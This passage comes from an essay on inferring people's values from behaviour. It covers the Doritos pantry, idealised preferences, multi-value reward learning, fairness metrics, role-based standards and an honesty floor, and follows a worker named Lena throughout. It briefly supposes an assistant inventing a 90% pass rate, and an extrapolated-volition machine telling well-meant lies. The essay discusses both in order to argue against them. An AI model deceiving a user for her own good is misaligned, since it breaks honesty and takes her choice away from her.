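Another approach keeps all the behaviour and tries to explain it. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags. The pantry detects that they run out quickly and orders bigger ones. It predicts very well what she will eat, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

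Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the designer cares about a state of mind that the data doesn't record and has to infer it from behaviour. They compare the task to sonar, where a submarine commander has to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound to convert an echo's return time into a distance. Designers similarly need a psychological theory of how people's wants and beliefs lead to what they do. Without such a theory, more data improves only the predictions of behaviour.

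The approach works best when an expert is trying to get something right. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Suppose a radiologist misses 4% of tumours when she is fresh and 5% when she is tired. A program trained on all her reports will learn from her judgements in both states. If each report recorded how long she had been working, the program could predict what she would say at the start of a shift. In 2023 Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no program for automating medical judgements that took fatigue into account.

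Everyone can agree that the fresh judgement about a tumour is the one to copy, because the patient either has a tumour or does not. No comparable fact settles which choice about Doritos to copy. Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" in a footnote as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. This definition puts the choices people make when planning their shopping above the choice to open the bag. Many people would accept that ranking for their own snacking, but it is still a value judgement. It is also not always a good rule, since Kleinberg and colleagues themselves note that practised, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar settings.

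The comparison with sonar is also a little too hopeful. An engineer can test a theory of sound against distances measured another way, but nobody can measure wants independently. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot supply the missing theory of how wants produce behaviour.

A good theory could still keep Lena's employer from making the worst mistake, which is to conclude that she dislikes training. It would separate her wish for the better job from her belief that she will fail. But she refused after careful thought, and if she reconsiders with the same beliefs and the same debt, she will arrive at −$1,200 again.

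### What a better-informed self would want

To correct her mistake about the pass rate, she needs information rather than more reflection. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her to want, in her actual situation. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

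The informed version of Lena acts as an adviser rather than choosing for herself, because the two are in different positions. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a training course, but she could still want Lena to take one.

Lena's ideal adviser would know about the 60% pass rate and the loan, so on the figures above she would advise against the course. If the adviser also knew that the lender postpones payments for anyone who asks, she would tell Lena to ask and then enrol. If the lender always refuses, a designer could go further and consider what Lena would want if she had no debt, which gives +$600. That would not be advice for her actual situation, but it might be a reason for the employer to lend her the money. "Idealised preferences" can therefore support leaving Lena alone, enrolling her or paying off her loan, depending on what the designer decides to idealise.

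David Sobel raised a difficulty with full information in 1994. To compare two lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like to live, but having tried the alternatives makes some lives impossible to appreciate. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of living society offers. An adviser who has lived as a stockbroker can't experience Amish life as that person does. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would have to recall them all at the end, and it is hard to see why her verdict at that moment should be reliable.

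Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the process would turn the adviser into somebody else. Suppose the informed Lena has experienced life as a surgeon and as a concert pianist, and now finds every warehouse job unbearable. The actual Lena has no obvious reason to care about that reaction. Railton could reply that the adviser is supposed to consider what would suit Lena as she is, but the adviser would have to judge this with tastes and a temperament that Lena doesn't share.

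These objections are serious for full information but much less so for a leaflet about pass rates. Most practical proposals are more like the leaflet. They avoid the problems Sobel and Rosati raise, but somebody has to decide which facts to include. A worker who learns that 60% pass might enrol, but might not if they also learn that new supervisors work every Saturday.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) extends idealisation to everyone. A machine would aim at what humanity would collectively want if people knew more, reasoned better and were more united. Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position* that designers would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before the machine had a target. They add that the machine would tell well-meant lies if an idealised humanity approved of such lies.

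### Learning several values with separate weights

A single reward function combines everything a person cares about. The method from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, described earlier, learns a separate weight for each named value, which should make it easier to see why someone acts as she does. Their results also show how these weights can mislead.

On the simulated Shanghai roads, travellers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One traveller gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The program reproduced this traveller's routes exactly and, in 95% of comparisons, correctly predicted which of two other routes the traveller would prefer. But it inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads on this network also tend to save fuel, so a wish to arrive early looks much like concern for the environment, and the 0.15 is not evidence that the traveller valued sustainability.

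Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to many people at once. Their program shows each person pairs of possible courses of action, and the person says which one serves each value better and which she prefers overall. The program then groups people who give the values similar weights and learns a way of acting for each group, so it doesn't have to average everyone together. In a test with 15 simulated firefighters who had five different sets of weights, it usually found four groups, and a group's weights matched its members' preferences in about 97% of comparisons. With 28 simulated drivers who had 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups, and the match was about 91%.

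The method depends on several assumptions that don't come from the data. The researchers supply the list of values and assume that people nearly agree on what each one means. They also assume that a fixed weight captures how much a value matters, which means that enough comfort can always make up for a loss of safety. Finally, they assume that every value on the list is worth promoting. If a company added racial uniformity to the list, the program would learn how much each recruiter cares about it and then look for ways to increase it.

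Lena's debt and low expectations account for all her refusals, and she has no special attachment to security. A program that knew only about "security" and "advancement" would instead explain them by giving security a heavy weight. Across a workforce, it might find a "security-minded" group whose members differ from their colleagues mainly in how much they owe. Separate weights are still better than a single number, because an employer who sees the word "security" may at least wonder why these workers need it so much.

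### Imposing fairness on what is learned

A designer can require the program to treat groups of workers fairly, instead of asking what each worker wants. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 debt-free workers would finish the course, but only 20 of its 100 workers with large debts would. The program correctly identifies these 80 people and offers places only to them. Three common measures of fairness then give different results.

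- **Demographic parity** requires the two groups to receive offers at the same rate. The rates are 60% and 20%, so the program misses this standard by 40 percentage points.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal rates of offers among those who would finish, and also among those who would not. The rates are 100% for both groups in the first case and 0% for both in the second, so the program passes.
- **Predictive rate parity** requires an offer, or the lack of one, to indicate the same chance of finishing in both groups. The program passes this too.

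This program makes no offer to Lena, who would drop out when the charges arrived. Demographic parity is the only fairness criterion it violates, and a company could meet that criterion and still pick other indebted workers instead of her.

Because real predictions are imperfect, it is generally impossible to satisfy all three standards at once. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) try to avoid choosing between them. They train a program to do at least as well as past decision-makers on accuracy and every fairness measure at the same time. During training, the program receives a penalty for each measure on which it fails to beat a set of past decisions by a margin, so nobody has to say how much accuracy a given amount of fairness is worth.

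They tested it on two standard datasets, one about household incomes and one about people who might reoffend. Each test compared the program with 50 sets of earlier decisions. It beat between 96% and 100% of them on all four measures at once, while a rival method designed to balance the same fairness measures never beat more than 42%. However, existing fairness algorithms, rather than people, had made these earlier decisions, in some tests from data in which the researchers had randomly changed 20% of the outcomes and group labels.

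Doing better than the past may also be too low a standard. On the income data, the program did better than every earlier set of decisions on predictive rate parity. But among men and women who received the same prediction, the share with high incomes differed by up to 18 percentage points. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes well-intentioned decision-makers and is "oblivious" to any idea of fairness outside the chosen measures. A company whose managers had always kept indebted workers off the course could easily improve on its record and still exclude nearly all of them.

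Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. The experiments compared men with women and people of different races, as most research on fairness does. Unless someone decides to compare people by debt, none of the three measures will detect Lena's case. Designers could ask people which measures they prefer, and Memarrast and colleagues mention earlier work that infers a fairness measure from people's answers to a series of comparisons. The result would then depend heavily on who was asked.

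### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, just as we expect a good teacher or accountant to do certain things whatever a particular student or client wants. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on these standards. They still consider learning a reward function from behaviour suitable for narrow tasks, such as planning a route, where people are happy to trade one value against another.

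Workers and employers might agree that a careers assistant should tell people about openings, correct mistaken beliefs about those openings, keep personal debts confidential and leave the decision to the worker. The assistant would then not need to work out which of the four figures represents Lena's true preference. It could show her all four and tell her how to ask the lender for more time. This seems closer to what a decent human adviser would do than anything the other repairs recommend.

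The problem with negotiation is that the employer may want the assistant to fill places on courses, and may have much more influence over the result than its warehouse staff. Lena's low expectations could also affect the result. If she assumes that training is for other people, she may not insist that the assistant mention it to her, so an agreement can reflect adapted preferences just as a record of choices can.

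Kazeev and Phan make the related objection that people with bad values can agree on a bad standard, which the procedure then makes look respectable. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require all relevant stakeholders to agree, so the people whom such a standard would harm could refuse. That protection is strong if those people are present, know their interests and can bear the consequences of refusing.

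### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want some standards to be non-negotiable. They cite surveys to show that majority opinion can be a poor guide. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and about 30% of adults worldwide think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. Under their proposed minimum standards, an AI system should solve the user's problem as competently as it can within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond these standards, it should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance growth against conservation.

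They argue that we can check each part of the floor against something other than people's approval: accuracy against the world, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone alike.

Competence is the goal and the other three are limits on how the system may pursue it, so a good result can't justify a lie. Suppose Lena's lender has agreed to postpone her payments. She hears that 60% of people pass but still thinks her own chance is 25%, so she expects the course to lose her $100. She would enrol if she believed her chance was above 30%. An assistant that aimed only at good results might tell her that 90% of people pass, and she would probably be better off if she believed it. Kazeev and Phan allow the assistant to choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but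 not to invent a figure.

The floor ensures that Lena gets accurate answers, but it doesn't ensure that she asks for very much or settle what counts as a good result for her. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, and that people can reasonably disagree about a contested goal. If Lena's goal is to get through the year without missing a payment, a competent assistant will help her do that and may never mention the course.

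The floor may also rule out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They present it as the reason an AI system would not endorse practices such as domestic violence. Yet by their own count, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant there could help a parent do it without saying anything false or breaking any law. They do say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would stay in place. In this case only those limits would stop the assistant from helping, and they rest on the judgement that children should not be hurt, which isn't one of the floor's four parts.

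Another objection is that the floor itself reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that the floor's parts are based on something outside anyone's preferences. This is true of accuracy, in that the pass rate is 60% whatever people would like it to be. But it doesn't follow that machines ought to be accurate when a comforting error would do, and that claim needs a separate defence. Most people would probably accept it, including those whose opinions on bribery Kazeev and Phan want to exclude.

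### Who gets to choose

Since each of these corrections requires a value judgement, designers could state that judgement explicitly. Critics worry that this would give designers too much power. A few engineers would decide that deliberate choices count for more than impulsive ones, or that a fairness measure should ignore debt, and their decision might apply to millions of people who never voted for it. Learning from behaviour seems more democratic because everyone's conduct contributes.

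But designers who leave their values unstated have still made value judgements. Lena's employer may never have discussed what training is for. Its program learned from the offers workers accepted, perhaps because the database recorded them, so a worker who refused three times stopped receiving offers. Kazeev and Phan make a similar point about chatbots trained on human ratings, which in practice follow the preferences of whichever raters the company paid. The manufacturer of the hospital software also made a value judgement when it used spending as a measure of need.

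This reply shows that designers keep their power when they leave their values unstated, but not that publishing the values reduces it. Publication could even make things worse if the whole industry adopted a single published floor, because its mistakes would then appear in every system. Hidden assumptions differ between companies, so a person whom one system treats badly may do better with another. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. But they also call the floor non-negotiable, so it isn't clear how much a challenge could change.

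The case for openness is therefore fairly modest but seems right. An employer that announces "We stop offering training after three refusals" has as much power over Lena as one whose program has learned to do the same. But her union can object to the announcement, while it might need years to find out what the program does.
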